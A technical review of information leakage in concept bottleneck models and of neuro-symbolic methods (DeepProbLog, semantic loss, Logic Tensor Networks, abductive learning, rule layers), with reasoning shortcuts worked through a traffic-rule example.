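Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A value could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

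To measure how much extra information concept values carry, researchers withheld some known factors from the concept list. They then calculated what share of the total uncertainty about each withheld factor the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed. In MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, the task was to name the object's shape, and the withheld factors included the arm's horizontal position. By this measure, a concept bottleneck's values removed 28% of the uncertainty about that position, an ordinary network's activations removed 35%, and models with a vector for each concept removed 43%. The bottleneck's values also revealed something about the arm's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

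Their remedy is an information penalty, which pulls each value towards a fixed target during training, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Random noise blurs any small differences that remain, so all images with a red light should get nearly the same value. The table compares ordinary concept bottlenecks with models trained under the strongest penalty. AwA2 contains animal photographs, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

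| Dataset | Withheld information revealed, ordinary | Same, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Same, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3d | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the concepts carry little information about the answer, and most of the ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy came from leakage. Every model in those rows predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so checking those predictions would not have revealed the leakage. The evidence is weaker on photographs, where the penalty barely changed the measured leakage on CIFAR-10 and there was little to remove on the bird and animal photographs.

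Under a light penalty, the Shapes3d model revealed only 2.5% of the withheld information and still classified every shape correctly. The withheld factors were the colours of the floor and the wall, so the measure could miss a value that encoded the shape directly.

The paper's title claims too much for models that convert their values to true or false before the output stage, because that conversion is a bottleneck. Two such designs scored 28% and 24% on MPI3D, about the same as the ordinary bottleneck model, because Almudévar and colleagues measured the values before the conversion. Their task accuracy was only 24%, so the output stage evidently could not use the extra information.

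### True-or-false concepts

The most direct remedy is to convert the values to true or false. If the extractor in the tree example reports "no red light" for both 0.02 and 0.30, the difference between them disappears. This lowers accuracy only slightly when the concept list is reasonably complete. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared otherwise similar models and found 67.3% accuracy with true-or-false concepts against 67.5% with probabilities on the birds, 68.8% against 69.6% on CIFAR-10, and 38.0% against 39.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

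A model can make up for the loss by better capturing how concepts occur together. Park's own model first predicts which of several typical combinations of concepts an image fits, such as a dressed-up look in which earrings and a necklace are both likely. It then predicts the individual concepts given that combination. It still passes only true-or-false concepts to the output stage, and it reached 72.4% on the birds, 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% on CIFAR-100.

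These models still let some extra information through the concept values. They average the output over many sets of true-or-false concepts, drawn according to the predicted probabilities, so a red-light value of 0.30 makes "stop" somewhat more likely than a value of 0.02 does. But the output stage can no longer magnify that difference into a firm decision.

Even strict true-or-false values can leak information if the extractor's mistakes follow a pattern, for example if it reports a red light mainly when there is a tree. A long list of concepts can also carry unintended information, even if the individual concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless true-or-false concepts, defined by random cuts through the space of images, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits in those images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept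 Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that irrelevant concepts can pass unintended information to the output stage. Under Makonnen and colleagues' definition, a value that always equals the true concept leaks nothing, even if the concept is meaningless and so doesn't help someone reading the explanation.

### Room for what the list omits

Another idea is to store the missing information separately, in the hope that the named concepts will then not leak. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the task with three numbers by adding one unlabelled value to the two named concepts. The named concepts still leaked, and the added value did not reliably learn the missing sign. Sometimes it picked up information about the named concepts instead.

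A side channel applies the same idea on a larger scale, sending many unlabelled numbers from the image network straight to the output stage. This can restore the accuracy of an ordinary network, but the named concepts no longer account for the whole decision, and correcting them may have little effect. Tapli and colleagues rejected side channels because they leave part of the decision unexplained by the named concepts, and instead trained their bottleneck to imitate a stronger classifier.

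### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage and stop trying to eliminate it. Concept lists in real applications are nearly always incomplete, he points out, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. A model without leakage then has to be inaccurate, and people will not use it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let each concept's representation consist of a part c̄_i that holds the concept and a remainder, and let r stand for all the remainders together. The conditions are

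- sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), so the remainders hold everything in the input x that helps to predict the output and that the true concepts leave out;
- localisation: I(y; c̄_i | r, ĉ_−i) ≈ I(y; c_i | c_−i), where "−i" means all concepts except i, so what a concept contributes to the output sits in its own part and not elsewhere.

To encourage both, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the output error after all named concepts have been set to their true values. He shows that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under idealised assumptions. It may also produce localisation, but this is a hypothesis based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

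His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with almost no leakage named 47.6% of the species correctly. A model with a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers, trained with the extra term, named 73.3%. The second model's concepts were about as accurate as the first's (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%), and correcting them improved its output. He also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points (4.5). Without the extra training term, the average was 2.0.

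He concludes from this that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable, and that anyone who does should define interpretability in a way that evidence could refute. He answers the complaint that its explanations are incomplete by pointing out that a leak-free model with the same 22 concepts cannot fully explain the species either, since it gives the same partial explanation and predicts much worse.

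The comparison of weights is less reassuring than it looks, because the five largest weights can match while the 500 unlabelled numbers, each with a small weight, jointly decide many of the cases. About 26 points of accuracy came from something other than the 22 named concepts, and a reader cannot tell from the explanation which photographs account for them.

A model's good response to corrections is also ambiguous evidence. Parisini and colleagues found that models that represent concepts as vectors and are trained with simulated corrections can learn to put more information about the output into the vector for a concept's true state than into the one for its false state. Correcting the concept then improves the output partly because the correction adds information about the answer. They saw this effect on two of five datasets, including the birds dataset.

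The two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, also turned out to be too weak. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can make the output arbitrarily worse even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Both sides want the value labelled "red light" to represent red lights, but they disagree about what to do when the list of concepts is too short for the task and nobody can extend it. Parisini and colleagues conclude that such a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model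 may learn to encode it in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

That example is a strong argument against leakage inside a named value but a weaker one against a clearly marked side channel, because the doctor can at least see that something unnamed contributed. For sorting bird photographs, I would accept the side channel and the extra 26 points. For a decision that someone must justify or answer for, I think Parisini and colleagues have the better case.

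### What happens to a rule

Suppose someone summarises the leaky car's output stage as "if pedestrian or red light, then stop". At the fallen tree, the car reports neither a pedestrian nor a red light but stops anyway, so the rule fails to explain the decision. Changing the rule to "stop if the red-light value exceeds 0.15" makes it fit both images. But a passenger reading the new rule will conclude that the car detected a possible red light, when it actually stopped because of the tree.

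A hand-written rule in the inference layer leaves less room for this. With no pedestrian in view, the car's probability of stopping equals its red-light value, so a value of 0.30 would not stop it. To make the car stop, training would have to push the value above 0.5, and anyone with concept labels would see the error. Without labels, the error can go unnoticed, and the model may learn a reasoning shortcut.

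Rules learned from leaky values can also mislead people about the subject being modeled. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a model's value for "increased tremors" can predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease are not strongly related in the data. In their digit experiment, the values for "is a 4" and "is a 5" helped tell odd digits from even ones in a dataset with no 4s or 5s.

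## Building hand-written rules into learning and prediction

An engineer who writes the traffic rule by hand may have thousands of dashcam images labelled "stop" or "go" but none labelled for pedestrians or red lights. The concept extractor has to learn these two concepts from the action labels and the rule. Marconato and colleagues compare four well-studied ways to do this. The first adds up probabilities, the second adds a penalty to training, the third replaces true and false with degrees of truth, and the fourth works back from the label to the concepts. The differences between them matter most when the extractor is unsure of the concepts, as it always is early in training.

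### Adding up the combinations a rule allows

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which a fact can hold with a stated probability, such as 0.1 for a burglary. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, let a neural network supply these probabilities. In simplified form, the probability of a label y for an image x is

p(y | x) = Σ_c 1[c and y satisfy the rule] · p(c | x)

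Here c runs over all combinations of concept values, and p(c | x) is the probability the extractor gives to c. The bracket equals 1 if the combination and the label together satisfy the rule, and 0 otherwise. If a rule allows several labels for the same combination, the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

In the traffic example, the extractor gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, there are four cases:

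| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, the probability of stopping calculated earlier.

Training minimises −ln p(y | x) for the correct label. This error is 0.083 if the label is "stop" and 2.53 if it is "go". If the extractor's red-light value is r and its pedestrian value is q, then p(stop) = r + q − rq. The slope is 1 − q = 0.8 with respect to r and 1 − r = 0.1 with respect to q, so a "stop" label pushes the red-light value up eight times as strongly as the pedestrian value. Training thus mostly reinforces the explanation that is already more probable, even if the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and can therefore end in a reasoning shortcut.

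Manhaeve and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on sums of handwritten digits. A one-line rule defined addition, and a network had to learn to read the digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. An ordinary network that sorted the pairs into the 19 possible sums learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. After training on single digits, the DeepProbLog program could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the rules and no further training, though accuracy was somewhat lower because there were more digits to misread.

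In another test, the rules specified a sorting procedure, and a network learned when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 numbers without error. An earlier system of the same type also did this after training on lists of two or three numbers, but its accuracy fell to 21% when the training lists had four numbers.

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.2 treats red lights and pedestrians as independent, but pedestrians tend to cross when the cars have a red light. Given only these two probabilities, the true probability of "pedestrian or red light" could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to represent this dependence. The extractor predicts one probability of a pedestrian when the light is red and another when it isn't, and an extra rule selects the one that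 applies. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.05 when the light isn't red, the probability of stopping is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905.

### A penalty for breaking the rule

The semantic loss uses the same sum in a different place. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it for a rule α and a list of predicted probabilities p as

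L(α, p) = −ln Σ_{c satisfies α} ∏_{i true in c} p_i · ∏_{i false in c} (1 − p_i)

up to a constant factor. The sum is the probability of getting a combination that satisfies the rule if each value is drawn at random according to its predicted probability. For an image labelled "stop", it is again 0.92, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.083.

This equals DeepProbLog's training error, but the network differs. Under the semantic loss, the network predicts the action directly from the image as well as predicting the concepts. Training minimises

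(error in the action) + w × (semantic loss)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Once training is over, the network's own "stop" output controls the car, without the rule.

The penalty also works on images without labels. Suppose the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.6, independently of the concepts. Its predictions satisfy the rule if there is a hazard and the car stops, or if there is no hazard and the car goes. The probability of this is 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.584, so the loss is 0.54. Training can lower the loss by raising the "stop" output.

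Xu and colleagues used this property with the simple rule that each image has exactly one correct class. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. On small pictures of clothing, also with 100 labels, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. When every image had a label, the penalty made almost no difference, because the networks already satisfied the rule on nearly all the training data.

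*DeepProbLog* programs can express more than this penalty can because they handle first-order logic, in which a rule can contain variables, as in "stop if any object X is a pedestrian and X is on the road". *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that the semantic loss handles only propositional logic, in which a rule refers to a fixed list of statements.

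### Degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks treat a concept's value as a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replace the logical connectives with arithmetic. In the usual version, called product logic, the replacements are

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = a × b
- a or b = a + b − a × b

Training minimises 1 minus the rule's average truth value over the labelled images. In the traffic example, "pedestrian or red light" has a truth value of 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as its probability.

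The two kinds of logic give different results when a concept appears twice. The statement "red light and red light" means the same as "red light", so its probability is 0.9, but the product rule gives it a truth value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. "Red light and no red light" has a probability of 0 but a truth value of 0.09. Rewriting a rule can therefore change its truth value even if the meaning stays the same. For example, "pedestrian or red light" is equivalent to "red light, or pedestrian and no red light". Product logic gives 0.92 for the first version and 0.902 for the second, while the probability is 0.92 for both.

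This can make a rule useless for training. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of their "exactly one class" rule. The first had a value of 1 whatever the network predicted, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing from either. The semantic loss avoids this because equivalent rules always get the same loss.

The numbers also differ in meaning. Fuzzy logic was designed for vague statements such as "the street is busy", which can be partly true. A traffic light is normally either red or not, and a value of 0.9 expresses uncertainty about which. Derkinderen and colleagues call much of this field's use of fuzzy logic relatively naive, because researchers mostly want a smooth substitute for true-or-false logic that they can train with.

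Its main attraction is that evaluating a rule takes only one small calculation per connective, with no sum over combinations. It also extends easily to rules about objects. A Logic Tensor Network represents each object by a list of numbers and each predicate, such as "is a pedestrian", by a function that turns the list into a truth value. "For all" and "there exists" become ways of combining the truth values of many objects. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the truth of "x equals y" is e raised to minus the distance between the two lists, so it is 1 for identical objects and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1. Researchers have since used the same approach to add rules to networks that are already trained.

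Other fuzzy logics define the connectives differently, which affects which detectors learn. In Gödel logic, "or" takes the larger of the two values, which gives 0.9 for the traffic example. Only the red-light value affects the result, so the pedestrian detector learns nothing from the image. In Łukasiewicz logic, "or" adds the values and caps the total at 1. Since 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1, the rule counts as completely true, and neither detector learns anything.

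Derkinderen and colleagues compared the logics by training otherwise identical systems on sums of two handwritten digits, with the rule built into the model. Probabilistic logic and product logic both reached 97.9% accuracy, while Gödel logic reached 64% and Łukasiewicz logic 0.9%. In a version of the task with longer numbers, product logic was about as accurate as probabilistic logic on most runs, but it failed to find a good solution in two runs out of ten because it treats different ways of proving the same answer as independent.

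### Working back from the label

Abductive learning starts from the label and asks which concepts could explain it. For each training image, it takes the extractor's most probable combination of concepts, c̄, and finds

ĉ = the combination closest to c̄ that satisfies the rule together with the label y

It then trains the extractor as if ĉ were a human-provided concept label.

In the traffic example, c̄ is "red light, no pedestrian". If the label is "stop", this combination already fits, and training reinforces it. If the label is "go", the only combination that fits is "no red light, no pedestrian", so training pushes the extractor toward predicting no red light for that input.

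When several explanations are equally close, the method has to pick one and may pick the wrong one. Suppose the extractor gives 0.4 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, so c̄ contains neither, but the label is "stop". Adding either concept would explain the label. If closeness means the number of changed concepts, the two explanations tie. If it also includes the extractor's probabilities, the method picks the red light, and the extractor trains on "red light, no pedestrian" as though this were certain. DeepProbLog would instead raise both values, with slopes of 0.8 for the red light and 0.6 for the pedestrian.

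Marconato and colleagues note that committing to one explanation makes abductive learning more likely to get stuck on a poor solution, a problem they also note in Logic Tensor Networks. But it also means the reasoning step doesn't have to be differentiable, because training doesn't need to calculate slopes through it. An engineer can therefore use an ordinary logic solver and keep the rule exactly as written. Manhaeve and colleagues describe an early version of abductive learning in which the program replaced more and more of the network's outputs with blanks until it could find a consistent explanation.

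### Which mistakes remain possible

A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule can still break it. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path between two points in a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. Without the penalty, only 7.0% of its outputs were valid paths between the two points. Adding the penalty, called the semantic loss, raised this to 69.9%. In a second test, the network had to rank four kinds of sushi by a person's preferences, and the penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%.

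A rule layer excludes such outputs by construction. The semantic probabilistic layer, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed to replace a network's last layer, computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · k(x, y) / Z(x)

where y is now a complete set of outputs, q is the probability the network would give it without the rule, k is 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z rescales the results to add up to 1. Take the network that gave 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.6 for "stop". Its outputs had a total probability of 0.584 of satisfying the rule, and 0.552 of this came from cases in which the car stops. The layer therefore raises the probability of stopping to 0.552 / 0.584 = 0.945. The combination "red light and go" gets a probability of exactly zero for every image. The layer can also represent dependence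 between outputs, so q does not have to treat them as independent.

The methods that apply the rule when making a prediction can still give different answers. Suppose the extractor gives a probability of 0.4 for a red light and 0.4 for a pedestrian. DeepProbLog computes a probability of stopping of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning first choose the most probable combination, which is "neither" at 0.36, and then apply the rule to it, so the car drives on despite a 64% chance that there is something to stop for. Both answers comply with the rule, but DeepProbLog's is safer here. It is also harder to explain, because a passenger who rounds each concept to yes or no will find no listed reason for the stop.

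Building the rule into the model can also make learning much easier. Derkinderen and colleagues compared the same probabilistic rule as a layer and as a penalty. They tested both versions on judging whether a 4-by-4 Sudoku made of handwritten digits was valid and on adding two numbers. The table gives medians over ten runs. The Sudoku score is average precision, for which guessing would give about 50%, and the other scores are accuracies.

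| Where the rule is | Sudoku | Sum of one-digit numbers | Sum of four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a layer | 99.7% | 97.9% | 91.8% |
| In a penalty | 52.7% | 97.3% | 0.04% |
| No rule | 52.7% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

With a layer, the network only has to read the digits because the rule does the arithmetic, whereas with a penalty it also has to learn the arithmetic, and the number of possible sums grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Both tasks favour layers because the rule fully determines the answer once the digits are known. Derkinderen and colleagues also didn't tune the weight of the penalty, and they present the results as a demonstration of their software, not as a final verdict. A penalty may do better on tasks where the rule settles only part of the answer, as it did for the paths and rankings.

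A rule layer's guarantee covers only the concepts the network predicts, so it does not help if the network misses a pedestrian. Such mistakes accumulate even when the rule is exact, as digit sums show. In Derkinderen and colleagues' tests of a more efficient addition rule, accuracy was 97.7% for one-digit numbers and 85.0% for ten-digit numbers. The arithmetic was correct in both cases, but the network had to read twenty digits for the longer sums instead of two.

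### What exact answers cost

Exact probabilistic reasoning slows down as the number of possible combinations grows, and two four-digit numbers already have 100 million combinations of digits. In general, the calculation is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Every known method for counting them takes exponential time in the worst case.

DeepProbLog avoids much of this work. It first collects only the facts and rules that matter for the question. For two digits that add up to 4, this leaves five pairs, from 0 + 4 to 4 + 0. It then writes the question as a single logical formula and compiles it into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. This last step is called knowledge compilation.

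The traffic rule shows how it works. "Pedestrian or red light" cannot simply become 0.2 + 0.9, because that counts the case with both hazards twice. Compilation rewrites the rule as

red light, or (pedestrian and no red light)

The two sides of the "or" now exclude each other, so their probabilities can be added. The two sides of the "and" involve different concepts, so under the independence assumption their probabilities can be multiplied. With r for the red-light value and q for the pedestrian value, the circuit is

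p(stop) = r + (1 − r) × q = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The program compiles the rule once and reuses the circuit for every image, filling in new values of r and q each time. A pass through the circuit gives the probability, and a second pass in the opposite direction gives the slopes for training. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. For the "exactly one class" rule with n classes, Xu and colleagues report that compilation reduces the work from about n² steps to about n. But some rules remain hard because their circuits are exponentially large.

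Much of the remaining time was due to poor use of hardware. The original DeepProbLog handled one example at a time and did its reasoning on the computer's main processor (CPU). DeepLog, a newer system from the same group at KU Leuven, translates different kinds of logic into circuits that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Derkinderen and colleagues measured the average time per question for the sum of two numbers:

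| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, CPU | DeepLog, CPU | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 ms | 0.011 ms | 0.0006 ms |
| 2 | 35 ms | 0.041 ms | 0.0015 ms |
| 3 | 132 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.15 ms |
| 4 | no result | 196 ms | 54 ms |

For one-digit numbers, DeepLog on a graphics processor is about 11,000 times faster than the original. The timings include running the neural network but not compiling the rule. Even with this better engineering, DeepLog's time on the graphics processor grows almost 100,000-fold between one-digit and four-digit numbers.

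Rewriting the rule helped more. Derkinderen and colleagues wrote it the way people add long numbers, column by column, carrying a digit to the next column. The time for a batch of questions then rose only from 5.2 ms for one-digit numbers to 6.1 ms for ten-digit numbers. They caution that most problems do not have such a convenient structure. When one does, the person who writes the rules has to notice it.

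The software has also become easier to use. In the version Manhaeve and colleagues described in 2026, a compiled rule is an ordinary component of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Adding a semantic loss to an existing training program takes a few lines of code, and a user can switch from probabilistic to fuzzy logic without changing the rest of the model.

### Larger problems

Several systems approximate the sum to handle larger problems. Scallop keeps only the most probable proofs of an answer. If it kept just one in the traffic example, it would keep "there is a red light" and output 0.9 instead of 0.92. The error is small, but the pedestrian detector would learn nothing from the image, because discarded proofs don't contribute to training. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to estimate the sum, and CTSketch compresses the table of inputs and answers into a smaller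 approximation.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a stored collection of combinations that satisfy the rules. Any solver can generate the collection before training starts. For each image, the paper's method, Soft-PNet, selects some combinations that fit the label and weights them by the probabilities the network assigns them. In the traffic rule, three combinations fit "stop", with probabilities of 0.18, 0.72 and 0.02. The simplest form of the weighting divides each probability by their total, 0.92. Adding the weights of the combinations that contain each concept then gives training targets of 0.98 for the red light and 0.22 for the pedestrian.

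Unlike abductive learning, this method considers several explanations at once. Each training pass took up to 50% less time than with a comparable model that used the semantic loss. Both models received one labelled example of each concept. The tests used pairs of digits, 4-by-4 Sudokus and scenes of simple coloured shapes. The scenes had too many solutions to list, so the method stored only a sample of them.

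None of these approximations guarantees valid outputs. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, November 2026) introduces a layer that does, by choosing a single valid output instead of adding up all of them. The method first compiles the rules so that each output has a list of conditions that depend only on the outputs before it. The layer then goes through the outputs in order, keeping the network's preferred value if it is allowed. Otherwise, it switches to the most probable allowed value and adjusts the probabilities to match. The compiled conditions ensure that no early choice leaves a later output without a valid value.

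The main test was to predict the path with the lowest total terrain weight between opposite corners of maps built from the video game Warcraft II. On 30-by-30 maps, DeepProbLog, the semantic probabilistic layer and a third exact method all exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. An ordinary image network produced valid paths 6.4% of the time, and the approximate methods that finished did no better. CASPER's paths were always valid, but only 12.1% were optimal, compared with 5.1% of the ordinary network's.

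The benefit came almost entirely from applying the rule at prediction time. When Konathala and colleagues trained a network with the CASPER layer and then removed the layer, only 9.4% of the network's paths were valid. When they added the layer to a network trained without it, all the paths were valid and 11.5% were optimal. An engineer could therefore add such a layer to an existing network without retraining it.

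CASPER also handled sums of up to 1,024 digits, at 240 seconds per pass through the training data. The earlier exact methods managed two digits but timed out at sixteen. CTSketch was as fast as CASPER, and A-NeSI took about four times as long. Unlike in DeepProbLog's original test, the models received full supervision instead of having to work out the digits from their sums, which made the task easier. The length of these sums is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a network that reads each digit correctly 99.5% of the time would get all 1,024 right in only 0.6% of cases.

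Compilation remains the bottleneck in the worst case. The computation it requires grows roughly as k^(w+1), where k is the largest number of values an output can take and w is the largest number of earlier outputs that constrain any one output after compilation. If each output depends only on the one before it, w is 1 however long the chain is, but if every output depends on all the others, the computation becomes exponential again.

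The order of the outputs also affects how the layer resolves conflicts between them. Suppose a car's network predicts both a red light and the action "go". If the concepts come first, CASPER keeps the red light and changes the action to "stop", but if the action comes first, it keeps "go" and changes the red light to "absent". Both results satisfy the traffic rule, so an engineer who wants the car to stop has to put the concepts before the action.

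## Correct answers reached through wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut is a solution in which a model obeys its rules and predicts the right labels even though its concepts stand for the wrong things. The car in the traffic example can learn one from images labelled only "stop" or "go". Suppose its extractor raises the "red light" value for pedestrians and the "pedestrian" value for red lights. For an image with a clear red light and a doubtful pedestrian, a correct extractor gives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and the swapped one gives 0.2 and 0.9. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so the probability of stopping is 0.92 in both cases. The same holds for every other image, so training does not favour the correct extractor.

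Unlike leakage, this fault can occur even when a concept's value carries no extra information. For example, the value called "red light" can be a strict yes or no that depends only on whether pedestrians are present.

The swap starts to matter when the rule changes. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing the car's concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Suppose the new rule lets the ambulance proceed if there is an emergency and no pedestrian. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps into the road, and the swapped extractor gives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The ambulance drives on with a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.1 if the extractor were correct. On an empty street with a red light, the same ambulance would probably wait.

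### What a shortcut damages

A model with shortcuts, by definition, predicts the training labels as accurately as a correct model. It also still complies with the rule, because an inference layer derives its output from the concept values, whatever those values refer to. Marconato and colleagues therefore consider such a model usable where people only need accurate and valid predictions. That holds as long as the rule and the kind of data stay the same.

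Wrong concepts make a model's explanations false even if conditions stay the same. A car that has swapped the concepts of pedestrian and red light correctly stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light, so the passenger gets a short, readable explanation that is false.

Reusing wrong concepts can cause problems outside ambulances too. For example, an engineer might train the car further on a task with stop signs, using the rule that a stop sign also means "stop". The extractor can then merge stop signs with its "red light" concept, which was already wrong.

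Wrong concepts can also undermine formal verification, though less obviously. To prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, an engineer needs a definition of "pedestrian", which neuro-symbolic verification takes from a trained concept extractor. If that extractor responds to red lights instead, even a flawless proof shows only that the car stops at red lights.

### Counting the alternatives

The number of shortcuts depends on how tightly the training examples constrain the concepts. For example, a program could learn to read handwritten digits from sums, with only two kinds of training example: pairs showing a 4 and a 5, labelled 9, and pairs showing a 3 and a 2, labelled 5. This example assumes that the program reads each image separately and gives all images of the same digit the same value from 0 to 9.

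The values for 4 and 5 must add up to 9, which allows ten pairs, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The values for 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which allows six. The two choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the training data perfectly, and 59 of them are shortcuts rather than the intended assignment.

A third kind of example, a 4 and a 2 labelled 6, links the two sums, so choosing a value for one digit fixes the other three. If images of 2 get the value 0, then 3 must get 5, 4 must get 6 and 5 must get 3. The value for 2 can be any digit from 0 to 5, so six assignments remain. Telling the program what any one of the four digits is leaves only the intended assignment.

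The general count has the same form. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the model reports in its place, and β the function that gives the label for a combination under the rule. Then

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over all the mappings α that the network could learn, and the final 1 removes the intended mapping.

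For the traffic rule, three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop" and one means "go". A model can map each "stop" combination to any of the three and still answer correctly. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, 26 of which are shortcuts, even if the training images cover every combination. In general, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the number of mappings by M^M, which is ten billion when M is ten.

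The formula counts only mappings in which the model is certain of its concepts. The count is the same for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning, because all three give the same label once the concepts are certain. Training can still find different solutions depending on the method.

### Why more data may not help

A larger training set removes a shortcut only if it contains a combination of concepts for which the shortcut gives a wrong label. Often no such combination exists. Suppose that two combinations c and c′ lead to the same label, and that f* is the correct extractor. Let f be an extractor that outputs c′ wherever f* outputs c and agrees with f* everywhere else. Both extractors lead to the same label on every possible image, so adding more labelled images cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. The argument assumes that the network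 is flexible enough to learn f.

If the count of shortcuts is zero, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts, provided three conditions hold. Each image must determine its concepts, each combination of concepts must determine the label, and spreading probability over combinations with different labels must give the inference layer no advantage. Probabilistic logic and some kinds of fuzzy logic meet the last condition.

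Both results concern unlimited data. For finite data, Marconato and colleagues describe a bound that Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 for models that read k objects separately with the same network. The bound applies if k copies of one concept value never lead to the same label as k copies of another. Digit sums meet this condition because doubling different digits always gives different sums, such as 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. The concept error is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error. For sums of two digits, this is the square root. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound therefore allows a model that gets 1% of the sums wrong to misread up to 10% of the digits.

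### Checking a task before training

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule and the data, so a designer can look for them before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this search as the problem of assigning a concept to each network output so that the training constraints hold. Any solution other than the intended one is a shortcut.

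They prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative solution shows that a task has a shortcut, and checking it is quick. Showing that there is none is as hard as showing that an arbitrary logical formula has no solution, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the exact probabilistic calculations in DeepProbLog. Finding the smallest set of additional constraints from a given list that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

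Checking only whether two concepts can trade places, as pedestrians and red lights can, may miss other wrong assignments that satisfy the constraints. Takemura and colleagues show this with a small example. Three kinds of image stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraints are that the second value follows the first and the third follows the second, counting in a circle so that 0 comes after 2. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one does not, so the assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit.

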